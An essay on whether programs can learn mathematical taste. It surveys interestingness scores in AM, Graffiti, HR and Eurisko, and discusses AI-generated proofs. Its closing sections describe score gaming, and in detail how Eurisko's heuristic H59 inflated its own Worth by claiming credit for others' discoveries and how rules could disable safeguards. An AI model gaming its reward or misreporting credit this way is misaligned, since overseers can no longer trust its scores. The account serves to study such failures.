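# Can Machines Learn Mathematical Taste for Reusable Abstractions?

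## What mathematical taste means and how a program could use it

Mathematical taste is the ability to rank definitions, results and questions by their value before anyone has shown that value. Mathematicians use it to decide which lemma to name, which conjecture to spend a year on, and which of several equivalent definitions to put in a textbook. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have tried to give programs this ability. Much of their work concerns abstractions, which are reusable named definitions, functions or lemmas that stand for something longer. The attempts differ mainly in where the ranking comes from. Some researchers wrote the rules by hand, some had the program measure how much a definition shortens other material, and others trained models on choices mathematicians had already made.

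### A useful definition and a pointless one

In *Two definitions of `definition'*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers gives a short definition of a prime number: a positive integer is prime if it has exactly two factors. We can define a new kind of number by changing "two" to "six": a positive integer is "hexal" if it has exactly six factors. The two definitions have the same number of letters. Both describe infinite sets (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on for the primes, and 12, 18, 20, 28, 32 and so on for the hexal numbers), and the same few lines of code can test membership in either.

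Of the two concepts, only the prime deserves a name. Every integer above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order of the factors, so facts about primes carry over to all the integers. Nothing comparable holds for hexal numbers. Even their most informative description uses primes, since a number is hexal when it is the fifth power of a prime, or the square of one prime times a different prime.

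Logic alone does not separate the two. The computer scientist Richard Lipton, in *definitions definitions do we need them* (2010), points out that a definition cannot be wrong, though it can be silly. A definition is also never strictly necessary. Anyone can state that there are infinitely many primes without the word "prime" by writing out the condition in full, and this only makes the sentence longer and harder to read.

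Theorems, unlike definitions, can be false, but truth is not much of a guide to which ones are worth having either. A program can list true statements mechanically by starting from the axioms, applying every rule of inference to everything on the list, adding the results and repeating. Researchers in the 1950s used this procedure as a baseline and called it the "British Museum algorithm". *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) remarks that it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden gives the simplest reason in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*: any theorem A has infinitely many consequences, beginning with "A and A".

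### Generate, score, keep, reuse

Programs that explore mathematics therefore run some version of the same loop. The program generates candidates, gives each one a number called an interestingness score, keeps the high-scoring ones, and builds its next candidates from those it has kept.

A program that starts with the relation "a divides b" and the ability to count can form the concept "has exactly n factors" for every n. A good scoring function would rate n = 2, which defines the primes, far above n = 6. If the program stores "prime" for reuse, it can soon form "two primes that differ by 2". If it stores "has exactly 6 factors" instead, it will spend the next round on pairs of numbers with 6 factors.

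The score matters so much because the number of candidates grows very quickly. Suppose a program holds 100 concepts and has ten ways of combining any two of them. One round produces 100 × 100 × 10 = 100,000 candidates. If the program kept them all, the next round would produce about 100 billion. The program therefore has to discard almost all of them, and when it discards a concept in the first round, it also loses every concept that depended on it. The last step of the loop provides evidence about the earlier steps, since a stored concept that never appears in later work was probably a mistake, but this evidence arrives only after the program has decided what to keep.

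### Theorems, questions and definitions

The candidates come in three kinds, and they are not equally easy to score.

A program can compute the length of a theorem's statement and proof, how many earlier results the proof uses, and how many areas of mathematics those results come from.

A question, such as a conjecture or an open problem, has no proof to evaluate, so a program that scores questions has to estimate whether existing methods could answer them and whether the answers would matter. Gangloff notes that many conjectures attract attention only after years of failed attempts to settle them, but that somebody first had to decide to state them, based on examples, partial evidence and connections to known results. An exploring program also has to decide which conjectures to state.

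Definitions are the hardest of the three. A definition has no proof, and it is neither true nor false. Its value lies in what it later makes possible. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a small example. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. One can prove this with school algebra, by checking that

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²,

but the identity seems to come from nowhere. Alternatively, take the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers a + bi with a and b whole and i² = −1, and define the norm of a + bi as a² + b². The norm of a product equals the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is exactly the norm of some Gaussian integer, so the theorem follows in one line, and the same ideas are now fundamental to number theory. On a larger scale, Avigad cites Riemann's zeta function, whose definition and first properties number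 theorists credit with making possible the proofs of the prime number theorem in 1896. In such cases most of the achievement lies in the definition. The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes the theorem he ranks as his second best as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right.

Tappenden's main example suggests that a program often could not recognise a good definition from its form. The example is the Legendre symbol, which number theorists define for an odd prime p and a whole number n. It is 0 if p divides n; otherwise it is 1 if n leaves the same remainder as some square on division by p, and −1 if it does not. The definition looks like a patchwork made to save space, and it does shorten statements and proofs. It turns the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about pairs of odd primes that otherwise needs separate cases,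 into a single formula, and it helped Dirichlet cut one of Gauss's proofs from eight cases to two. But its real justification came from a far more general reciprocity law, which mathematicians reached after nearly two centuries of work, counting from Euler. That law is built on a function called the Artin symbol, and the Legendre symbol turned out to be a special case of the Artin symbol. Tappenden concludes that one cannot tell from a definition's syntax whether it is artificial.

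Even "prime" has a history of this kind. Among the ordinary whole numbers above 1, having exactly two factors is equivalent to a second property, that whenever the number divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. In larger number systems the two properties are not always equivalent. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 2 has only trivial factorisations, but it divides 6 = (1 − √−5)(1 + √−5) without dividing either factor. Algebraic number theorists use "prime" for the second property, because the most significant facts about primes depend on it, and call the first "irreducible". A score based on which ordinary whole numbers each definition picks out would have rated the two equally, and a preference for brevity would have favoured the two-factor definition. The value of a theorem seems easier to predict than that of a definition. On the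 large library that Gangloff studied, measurements available before anyone used a result predicted mathematicians' choices of theorems much better than their choices of definitions.

### Lean, Mathlib and the vocabulary of scoring

That library is Mathlib, the main shared library of machine-checked mathematics for Lean, a widely used proof assistant. In a proof assistant, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step. If a user tries to prove that there are infinitely many primes but leaves a gap in the argument, Lean rejects the proof. The version of Mathlib in Gangloff's study contains 237,115 hand-written theorems, and contributors' documentation for its files lists 3,205 of them, a little over 1%, as main results. Mathlib gives researchers a complete record of which results depend on which, and some evidence of what people thought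 important.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. One popular proxy for how interesting a theorem is divides the length of its proof by the length of its statement. The idea is that a short claim with a long proof is probably deep. Gangloff gives counterexamples in both directions. Some dull calculations have short statements and very long proofs, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines.

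Gaming a score means raising it without raising the value it was meant to measure. A program rewarded for a high ratio of proof length to statement length could pad its proofs with detours, or fill its library with short arithmetical facts that take thousands of steps to verify. The program need not intend to cheat, because a search for high scores will find such statements if they exist.

A judge is a language model that rates or compares results or ideas. Gangloff asks a judge to rate a Mathlib theorem with a single digit, from 0 for a routine technical lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. Gangloff replaces the theorem's name with a placeholder, since a name such as "fermat_little" could reveal how well known the result is. The final score is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts 60% on 6 and 40% on 7, the theorem scores 6.4.

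A reward model is trained to predict preferences or outcomes, and developers use its scores to train another model. For example, they might collect thousands of pairs of conjectures, record which one mathematicians preferred in each pair, and train the reward model to score the preferred one higher. They would then train a second model to write conjectures that the reward model scores highly. The second model can learn to exploit any flaw in the reward model's scoring.

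To measure how well a score agrees with human choices, researchers often report its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose mathematicians selected two theorems, which a program scores 8 and 5, and did not select three others, which it scores 6, 3 and 1. The program ranks the selected theorem higher in five of the six possible pairs of a selected and an unselected theorem, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on how rare the selected items are, which is useful when they make up only about one theorem in seventy.

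### Whether taste tracks anything

Scoring mathematical taste assumes that there is a standard for the score to agree with. In *The Mathematician* (1947), John von Neumann argued that mathematicians' criteria of selection, and of success, are "mainly aesthetical". He wrote that theoretical physicists have to resolve problems that come from outside, usually from an experiment that contradicts a theory, while mathematicians are free to choose their problems. Mathematicians, in his view, look for a theory that covers many apparently unrelated cases simply, or a problem that is easy to state and very hard to approach until a surprising twist makes it easy. If an argument is long, they expect some simple general principle to explain the complications.

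Von Neumann also thought that this freedom was dangerous. A field far from its empirical sources may develop "along the line of least resistance" and break up into insignificant branches. Neighbouring subjects with closer ties to experience can protect it, as can people with exceptionally good taste, but once the decline had set in, von Neumann saw no remedy except to bring in empirical ideas again. This worry is quite relevant to a program that builds each round of concepts from its own previous output. The physicist and mathematician Peter Woit discussed the essay for this reason in the blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*. In the comments there, Peter Shor suggested that an outward sign of good taste is when a theorem from one discipline turns out to be exactly the tool needed in another. Shor asked whether this would keep happening if computers were free to choose new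 directions.

Shor's sign could be counted. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* bases its account of taste on the same idea. It compares mathematics to the standard library of a programming language, which is good to the extent that it shortens the programs people write with it. Mathematicians whose results shorten later proofs attract more citations, students and imitators than those who choose barren topics. Over generations, this selection leaves behind habits and preferences that work even though nobody can fully justify them, and mathematicians experience them as a sense of beauty. On this view, a program could in principle learn taste from records of reuse.

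The essay offers an analogy and a plausible history but no measurements, and the quantity it relies on can be observed only late. It conflicts with von Neumann less than one might expect, because a simple theory that covers many cases is also a short description of them, and a short statement that resists proof is roughly what the ratio of proof length to statement length is meant to capture. It disagrees more sharply with Braverman (2026), who holds in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that most theorems are significant because of the value people assign to them. On his view, the mathematical community may revise that value, and AI can help to explore and evaluate, but AI cannot decide what matters to people. If a lemma is used in a thousand later proofs and no mathematician finds it interesting, Gwern's account implies that the mathematicians have probably missed something, while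 Braverman's leaves the final judgment to them. Anyone who builds a score has to take a side, at least in practice, by choosing whether to fit it to records of use or to records of human choice.

### Why selection has become the constraint

For a long time mathematicians could avoid much of this argument because they had their own proxy for value. Braverman describes the custom of judging that a result mattered if it advanced an established goal or broke through a notoriously hard barrier. Zibrowius (2026) writes more bluntly in *Disgusted by AI?* that what the community has always valued most is being first to prove something. Difficulty was a serviceable guide to value while proofs took a lot of work to produce.

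Mathematical results now often take little effort to produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that, according to DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), claim full or partial solutions to 372 longstanding open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). A mathematician who read one manuscript a week would need almost fourteen years to read them all. DeMillo and Lipton call the release industrial pollution and argue that people will not have enough attention to separate signal from noise. One can agree that attention is the scarce resource without calling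 the release pollution.

Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and passed several independent checks. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages. The proof may contain lemmas and definitions that deserve a name and a place in textbooks, but Lean checks only whether they are correct, which doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

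In both cases people supplied the questions. Gangloff observes that language models have recently succeeded in pursuing fixed objectives within a relatively fixed framework of concepts, whereas mathematicians also choose which questions to formulate and which definitions to write down. A program that made these choices itself would have to judge what was worth proving without a list of famous problems to guide it.

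## Interestingness scores written by hand: AM, Graffiti and HR

The first discovery programs got their taste from rules written by a programmer. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program of the same name that began with 115 elementary concepts, such as set, union and equality, but no concept of number. It also had 242 heuristics, rules of thumb with an if-part that tests the situation and a then-part that acts on it. Some heuristics proposed work and others rated it. In about an hour of computer time, AM carried out a few hundred tasks and grew to some 300 concepts, including the natural numbers, multiplication and the primes.

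### How AM chose its next task

AM stored each concept as a record with up to 25 slots. The record for the primes had slots for definitions, examples (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), near misses (0 and 1), generalisations and conjectures. Another slot, called Worth, held the concept's interestingness score on a scale from 0 to 1000, which was 800 for the primes. Most slots of most concepts were empty, and nearly all of AM's work was filling slots or checking their contents.

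At any moment about 4,000 slots were open to filling, and one task took ten or twenty seconds, so AM could attempt only a small fraction of them. It kept an agenda, a list of the tasks that some heuristic had proposed. The heuristic had to attach a reason to each task and rate that reason from 0 to 1000. AM then computed a priority:

priority = R × (0.2 × worth of the action + 0.3 × worth of the slot + 0.5 × Worth of the concept)

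AM computed R by squaring the ratings of all the reasons, adding them, taking the square root, dividing by 1000 and capping the result at 1. Lenat works through the task "check the examples of primes". The action "check" is worth 100, the slot "examples" 700 and the concept 800, so their weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Four reasons with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500 give R = 0.648, so the priority is 0.648 × 630 = 408. AM always ran the task with the highest priority. The priority also determined how much processor time a task got, which was about 41 seconds for a priority of 408.

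Lenat wrote the formula as a first guess and kept it because it worked. The reasons were fixed English phrases that AM could compare but not interpret. Most of the judgement therefore came from the small rating formulas inside the heuristics, which Lenat had also written by hand.

### From sets to primes

AM's route to the primes started with equality of lists. It tested random pairs of lists and found that very few were equal. One of its heuristics proposes generalising any predicate that holds occasionally, but in fewer than 5% of trials. The reason for generalising gets a rating of three times the ratio of failures to successes. In Lenat's illustration, 2 pairs out of 244 are equal, so the rating is 3 × 242/2 = 363. AM generalised equality to the relation "has the same length as".

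A second heuristic, Canonize, then searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal. AM did this by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that any list of five things became five Ts. The user named these lists of Ts "Numbers".

AM gave multiplication a high Worth because it had reached it by several routes. It then formed the inverse operation, which maps a number to all the ways of writing it as a product. For 12, these are 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. Together, their factors are all the divisors of 12 except 1.

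The next heuristic led AM to the primes. When an operation maps the members of a set A to ordered values, the heuristic proposes a new concept consisting of the members with extreme values. AM applied it to the number of divisors and defined the numbers with 0, 1, 2 and 3 divisors. It found no numbers with 0 divisors, one with 1 divisor (the number 1), 24 with 2 and 11 with 3. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the scores of the concepts involved. Numbers with two divisors went from 100 to 600, and numbers with three divisors from 200 to 700.

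At that point, AM rated the squares of primes above the primes. The record that gives primes a Worth of 800 also lists two later conjectures about them, unique factorisation and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

The rule about extremes also explains why AM did not explore Gowers's hexal numbers, since six is neither a very small nor a very large number of divisors. Lenat had collected such rules by working backwards from known discoveries, and his thesis uses the primes to illustrate this one, so AM's rediscovery of the primes is less surprising than it looks. AM also applied the rule to the intersection of sets, which gave the concept of disjoint sets, and to the largest numbers of divisors, which led it to numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number. Lenat had thought these numbers not worth studying, and later learned that Ramanujan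 had studied them in 1915.

Lenat counted about 200 new concepts that AM defined. He judged about 130 acceptable, including about 25 that were significant, and 60 or 70 useless, such as the set of even primes. The useless ones ended up with much lower Worths and received about half as many tasks. This is some evidence that the score worked, although Lenat both wrote the rules and graded the concepts.

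### What happened when Lenat changed the scores

Lenat deliberately damaged parts of AM and reported the results, which was unusual at the time. He made the following changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| All starting Worths reset to 200 (they had ranged from 100 to 600) | Largely the same major discoveries in the same order, each taking about three times as long |
| All Worths, including those of new concepts, held at 200 | A delay of about fivefold that grew as the run went on, with leaps between unrelated topics |
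| Next task drawn at random from the top 20 | About three times slower |
| Next task drawn at random from the whole agenda, with nothing pruned and starting Worths at 200 | Slower by at least a couple of orders of magnitude |
| Priority computed from the number of reasons, ignoring their ratings | Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top, and some kinds of task never ran |
| Equality removed from the starting concepts | No numbers; AM spent its time on minor variations of data structures |
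| Cartesian product added to the starting concepts | Multiplication discovered by a new route and explored for longer |

The starting Worths affected how fast AM made its discoveries much more than which discoveries it made. When Lenat set them all to the same value, overrated concepts soon proved unproductive and underrated ones regained their scores. The ratings of the reasons mattered more, and AM also needed to record which new concepts had done well. Removing the starting concept of equality did more lasting damage than any change to the Worths, because AM had reached numbers by generalising it and found no other way to reach them.

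AM's results are qualitative. Lenat withheld the exact timings from the first experiment because he thought they were likely to mislead. He also decided against removing heuristics systematically, which would have been the most informative test, partly because some had never fired and others existed only to correct a specific fault. The nearest substitute was a trial in plane geometry, for which he added concepts such as point, line and triangle but no new heuristics. AM still arrived at congruent and similar triangles, so at least some of the heuristics were general.

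### Why AM worked

Other researchers could not easily tell which part of AM produced its results. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in their case study *AM*, called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure" and used the program to illustrate a wider problem. They argued that much AI research rested on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content was unclear.

The thesis gives grounds for the complaint. Its task list for AM's best run records that the user supplied algorithms for square roots, the inverse of multiplication and divisors, although Lenat wrote that AM had no help from the user in that run. The user's names for concepts may also have helped. Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that users told AM a concept was interesting by naming it. Of the 43 heuristics that rated concepts, 33 passed on interest from somewhere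 else, so naming one concept could raise the scores of many related concepts.

Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, found a related weakness after rebuilding part of AM. Canonize, the heuristic behind the step from lists to numbers, fired only once. It could recognise a few ways of grouping lists, all fixed in advance, and could not be applied to its own output. AM had produced lists of Ts with some interesting properties, but according to Haase, Lenat connected them to the idea of number by naming them. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless the process that creates its new concepts can also build on them.

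Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of *Artificial Intelligence* with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed much of AM's success to representation, meaning the language in which a program writes its concepts. Lenat had set out the argument in detail a year earlier in *EURISKO*. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with roots in mathematical logic. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a definition of lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. On this view, AM was searching through small Lisp programs, and it did well because useful mathematics happens to be common among them. Lenat conceded that this made AM's success look "more like a fluke".

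The same argument explains why AM declined. AM built new concepts on earlier new ones, and their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Combining and altering these longer definitions no longer produced a high proportion of useful results. The likely reason is that the number of possible definitions grows rapidly with length. A language with ten symbols has 1,000 strings of length three and ten billion of length ten, and there is no reason to expect useful concepts to multiply as fast. Lenat had a worse version of the problem when he tried to have heuristics invent heuristics for AM's successor, Eurisko, because some of those rules ran to more than a page of code.

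Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, was not persuaded by the three explanations Lenat had published of AM's success and limits. Lenat had credited the heuristics in his thesis and the representation in his work with Brown, and in a 1987 paper with Edward Feigenbaum had blamed the limits on a lack of common-sense knowledge. Nobody had tested any of these explanations rigorously. Dietterich proposed a fourth, that the operations for making new concepts generate a space dense in interesting mathematics. If so, neither the heuristics nor Lisp matters much, and a brute-force search with the same operations would find the same things with a tolerable amount of extra computation. Dietterich added that AM rarely used the operations that edit Lisp code directly. To support the fourth explanation, Dietterich cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscover addition,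 multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more when a program simply applies them all.

AM's experiments partly support this. AM still made its main discoveries when all the starting Worths were set equal, as one would expect if the space were dense. But choosing tasks at random from the whole agenda made AM at least a hundred times slower, so some form of selection mattered a lot. Shen also knew which concepts the operators ought to reach. Choosing the starting concepts and operations with the answer in mind already involves some taste, which makes it hard to say how much the score contributed.

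### Graffiti's test for a new bound

Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz dating from the late 1980s, does much less than AM and has contributed much more to mathematics. It works mainly on graphs, which are collections of points (nodes) with lines (edges) joining some of them. Graph theorists describe a graph by its invariants, numbers that do not depend on how one draws it. Graffiti takes a stock of invariants from Fajtlowicz and conjectures that one sum of them never exceeds another. Colton and colleagues give its eighteenth conjecture as an example:

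chromatic number + radius ≤ maximum degree + frequency of the maximum degree

The chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to colour the nodes so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The radius is the greatest distance from the most central node to any other. The degree of a node is the number of edges that meet there. Three nodes in a row need two colours, and the middle node is one step from each of the others, so the left side is 2 + 1 = 3. The middle node is the only one with degree 2, the highest in the graph, so the right side is also 2 + 1 = 3. The conjecture therefore holds for this graph, with the two sides equal.

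Graffiti needs filters because infinitely many true inequalities are worthless. The "beagle" filter discards a conjecture whose two sides mean nearly the same thing, such as the claim that an invariant is at most itself plus one. When Fajtlowicz asks for conjectures about a special class of graphs, the "echo" filter rejects any that also hold for a larger class, since they are not specific to the smaller one.

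The most original filter is the "dalmatian". Suppose Graffiti has already conjectured several upper bounds on an invariant p. It accepts a new bound q only if, for at least one graph in its database, q is lower than every earlier bound. The following made-up example has three stored graphs and two earlier bounds.

| | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual value of p | 2 | 3 | 4 |
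| First earlier bound | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second earlier bound | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Candidate 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The best earlier bounds are 4, 4 and 6. Candidate 1 gives 5 for graph C, which improves on 6, so Graffiti keeps it. Candidate 2 never improves on an earlier bound, so Graffiti drops it, even though it may well be true.

This filter also limits the number of conjectures Graffiti accepts. In the example, the best earlier bounds exceed the true values by 2, 1 and 2, for a total gap of 5. If all the bounds are whole numbers, each accepted conjecture must reduce that total by at least 1, so Graffiti can accept at most five more bounds on p before someone adds a graph. The database holds only graphs that have disproved an earlier conjecture, so new graphs come mostly from refutations. A false conjecture can pass the filter by fitting the stored graphs too closely, but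 once a mathematician refutes it, adding the counterexample to the database makes similar mistakes harder.

Fajtlowicz worked on the surviving conjectures himself, dropped those that were easy to prove, recorded the rest in a document called "Writing on the Wall", and sent promising ones to graph theorists who might be interested. Colton and colleagues counted more than 60 papers on these conjectures, and they attribute some of this success to the form the conjectures take. Many invariants take a long time to compute, so a bound is useful in itself, and proving one is often hard. The only new concepts Graffiti makes are sums of invariants that people had already found worth defining. Its filters choose well among statements, but Fajtlowicz makes the harder choice of definitions.

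### HR's measures, tried on prime and hexal numbers

HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues began in the 1990s, does form concepts, and it scores them with general measures that do not depend on the subject. It stores each concept as a table of examples and makes new tables from old ones with ten production rules, which specialise, generalise, combine or negate them. To choose which concept to build on next, HR takes a weighted sum of several measures, and the user sets the weights. Colton and colleagues describe three of these as inverse proportions, and they define a fourth quantity, applicability, that several discovery programs use in some form. With the constants of proportionality set to 1, the formulas are:

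- parsimony = 1 / (size of the concept's table)
- novelty = 1 / (number of concepts so far that sort the examples into the same groups)
- comprehensibility = 1 / (number of earlier concepts used to build this one)
- applicability = (stored examples that the concept covers) / (all stored examples)

The survey calls the third measure "complexity", though a high value means a simple concept. The novelty formula gives a way of sorting the examples a lower score each time another concept sorts them the same way.

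If the stored examples are the numbers from 1 to 20, they include eight primes and three hexal numbers (12, 18 and 20). Both concepts build on two earlier ones, "divisor" and "number of divisors". Suppose three concepts so far, including "not prime", have separated the primes from the other numbers, and only one has separated out the hexal numbers.

| Measure | Prime | Hexal |
|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1/8 = 0.13 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
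| Novelty | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Comprehensibility | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Applicability | 8/20 = 0.4 | 3/20 = 0.15 |

With equal weights on the first three measures, the hexal numbers score 0.61 and the primes 0.32. The primes score higher only on applicability, and higher applicability lowers parsimony because a concept that covers more examples has a larger table. Primes are valuable for their role in theorems about other numbers, which none of the four measures captures.

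HR partly remedies this by also rating a concept by the conjectures in which it appears. When a new table is identical to an old one, HR conjectures that the two definitions are equivalent and passes the claim to Otter, an automatic theorem prover. In group theory, HR found that the elements satisfying a ∗ a = a were exactly the identity elements, and Otter proved it easily. HR rates an equivalence as surprising when the two definitions have little of their construction in common, and it treats a long proof as a sign of difficulty. Concepts in surprising or difficult conjectures score higher. If Otter fails, the program MACE looks for a counterexample. HR adds any that MACE finds to its examples and recalculates its measures.

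One of HR's theorems shows how primes could score higher. If the divisors of a number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, the divisors of 16 are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31, and there are five of them. A score that rewards such theorems should eventually rank primes above the hexal numbers. But HR has to find the theorems first, and until then it uses the cruder measures to choose what to explore.

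HR does better when the user supplies a target. It can then measure how close each concept comes to that target and needs no general theory of interest. When set to find a function that distinguishes the finite groups with up to six elements, HR produced one that counts the triples (a, b, c) for which a ∗ b = c and b ∗ c = a. The counts are 8 and 16 for the two groups with four elements, and 12 and 18 for the two with six. HR's main success without a target was in number theory, where it identified 14 interesting sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia of integer sequences. Colton and colleagues, who were reporting on their own program, believed that all but one were new to mathematics.

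### What five programs had in common

Colton and colleagues compared AM, Graffiti and HR with two other programs. Susan Epstein's GT formed concepts and proved theorems in graph theory, and a system by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues proved that certain diagrams in plane geometry cannot exist. Colton and colleagues found six notions of interest across the five programs. A conjecture should fit the known examples. A result should be new, surprising, applicable to a suitable range of cases, simple enough to understand, and useful for any purpose the user has set.

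The programs differed much more in how they used these notions than in which ones they used. Colton and colleagues point out that one program could rate the concept of an even prime as interesting because it yields the theorem that 2 is the only even prime, while another could rate it as dull because it has only one example. AM lowered a concept's score if a search found few examples, and GT discarded such concepts, whereas HR's parsimony measure favors concepts with small tables. A programmer has to settle such conflicts by choosing weights, and the right weights may differ between concepts.

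The survey also separates measures that a program computes once, when it forms a concept, such as HR's count of construction steps, from measures that it updates as the theory grows, such as AM's Worth. Updating helps only if the program works on the concept long enough to learn something about it. AM defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, filled in some examples and checked them. Its heuristics, which Lenat had written for sets and simple operations, found no pattern, and AM could not write new rating formulas to suit exponentiation. It therefore dropped the concept, which Lenat lists among the reasons its progress in number theory stopped.

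## Eurisko and the heuristic that credited itself

AM could rate new concepts only with the rules Lenat had given it. By the time Stanford accepted his thesis in 1976, Lenat was already working on a successor, Eurisko, meant to remove this limit. Eurisko stored each heuristic as a concept, in the same kind of record (a "unit") that it used for sets or numbers. The unit had slots for the heuristic's conditions, actions, history of use and score. A heuristic that could examine, rate or alter a concept could therefore do the same to another heuristic, or to itself.

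In a run that Lenat (1981) logged on 20 March of that year, Eurisko applied its rule H1 to itself. H1 looks for actions that occasionally produce something valuable but usually produce rubbish, and it proposes a search for narrower versions of them. More than four-fifths of H1's own results were rubbish, so H1 fit that description. Eurisko made five variants of H1, each with a change to one randomly chosen slot. Two of these changes could not have made H1 any better at finding things, because one altered only its short description and the other only a number in the instruction that prints messages to the user.

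Earlier attempts had gone much worse, because altering the long blocks of Lisp in a heuristic almost always ruined it. Lenat gradually divided these blocks among dozens of specialised slots, such as one for defining new concepts and one for printing at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and a high proportion of the altered heuristics became usable.

In elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. It rated 200 of them as interesting, and Lenat agreed after inspecting them. Eleven of the 200 were useful heuristics. One was to look for a fast algorithm for an inverse operation before using the inverse at all. Eurisko derived it from the fact that multiplying is quick but listing all of a number's factorisations is slow. But Eurisko found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. AM had stalled because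 it lacked such heuristics, so in mathematics Eurisko did not solve the problem that had motivated it.

### Worth and MyWorth

AM used a single Worth for both how valuable a concept was and how much the program gained by working on it. Eurisko separated the two. Slots whose names begin with "My" describe the unit as a piece of data in the program, and the other slots describe the thing the unit represents. Lenat's example is EnergyGun, a weapon in a space war game. A Creator slot would contain the name of the gun's fictional inventor, while the MyCreator slot contains the name of Lenat, who typed the unit in on 4 June 1981.

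Worth measures how useful energy guns are on a ship. MyWorth measures how useful the unit representing them has been to Eurisko, which depends on how compact the unit is, how little computer time it has wasted, and how many good analogies and modifications have come from it. Both started at 500 on a scale from 0 to 1000. Simulated battles showed that a ship could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and after that the ships carrying them kept losing, so Worth fell to 100. Eurisko also spent some time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons but found little of use, so MyWorth fell to 400.

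Eurisko also concluded from the lost battles that a ship should not carry many weapons that cannot hit anything at one of the ranges. Energy guns cannot hit at long range, so this general rule fitted the evidence, and Lenat considered it a good one. But the guns had failed mainly because of the armour. The battles provided reliable evidence about which ships lost but much weaker evidence about why, and a program that rates its own rules has to get the causes right too.

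### How H59 raised its score

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly rose to nearly the highest possible Worth (999). At first, Lenat could not see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever a rule produced a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat does not give the formula that turned discoveries into Worth, but the case implies that a heuristic gained Worth when conjectures that listed it as a discoverer succeeded. That is a sensible way to reward good rules as long as the names are accurate. Suppose ten rules each find five valuable conjectures in a week, and each gets credit for its five. H59 gets credit for all fifty without having to find any, because it only has to check for a high number in the Worth slot and add its name.

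*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, describes the trick slightly differently. In this account, the heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and inserted its own name in their MyCreator slots. The mechanism and its effect on the score are the same in both accounts.

In the log from March 1981, each task on the agenda carried a note such as "CreditTo H7", naming the rules behind it. Another rule, H2, checked the creditors of newly made units and deleted any whose products had never been useful and whose Worth had fallen to 175 or less. A rule with a Worth near 999 would have been safe from H2. It would also have run more often, since Eurisko gave priority to rules with a higher Worth when other considerations were equal.

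Eurisko could change the names and numbers behind its scores as easily as anything else. H1's formula for the Worth of the conjectures it proposed depended partly on H1's own Worth. In one of the five variants, Eurisko had replaced one rule's name with another's in the formula, so that part of the calculation used a different rule's Worth. In the same run, Eurisko copied the unit that describes the Worth slot and changed the copy's own Worth from 300 to 272. Lenat does not explain how H59 arose, but replacing a name in this way could easily turn a rule that credits another rule into one that credits itself.

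Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. A check could remove a rule's name from any conjecture it did not help to find, but a rule could weaken that check or alter the records it used. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules, and one that happened to disable the check would gain Worth and run more often.

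Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. He does not list what it contained, but to stop H59 it must at least have restricted write access to the credit records. It would not have stopped a rule from earning credit in the normal way by proposing conjectures that the Worth formulas overrated, since that requires no access to the code.

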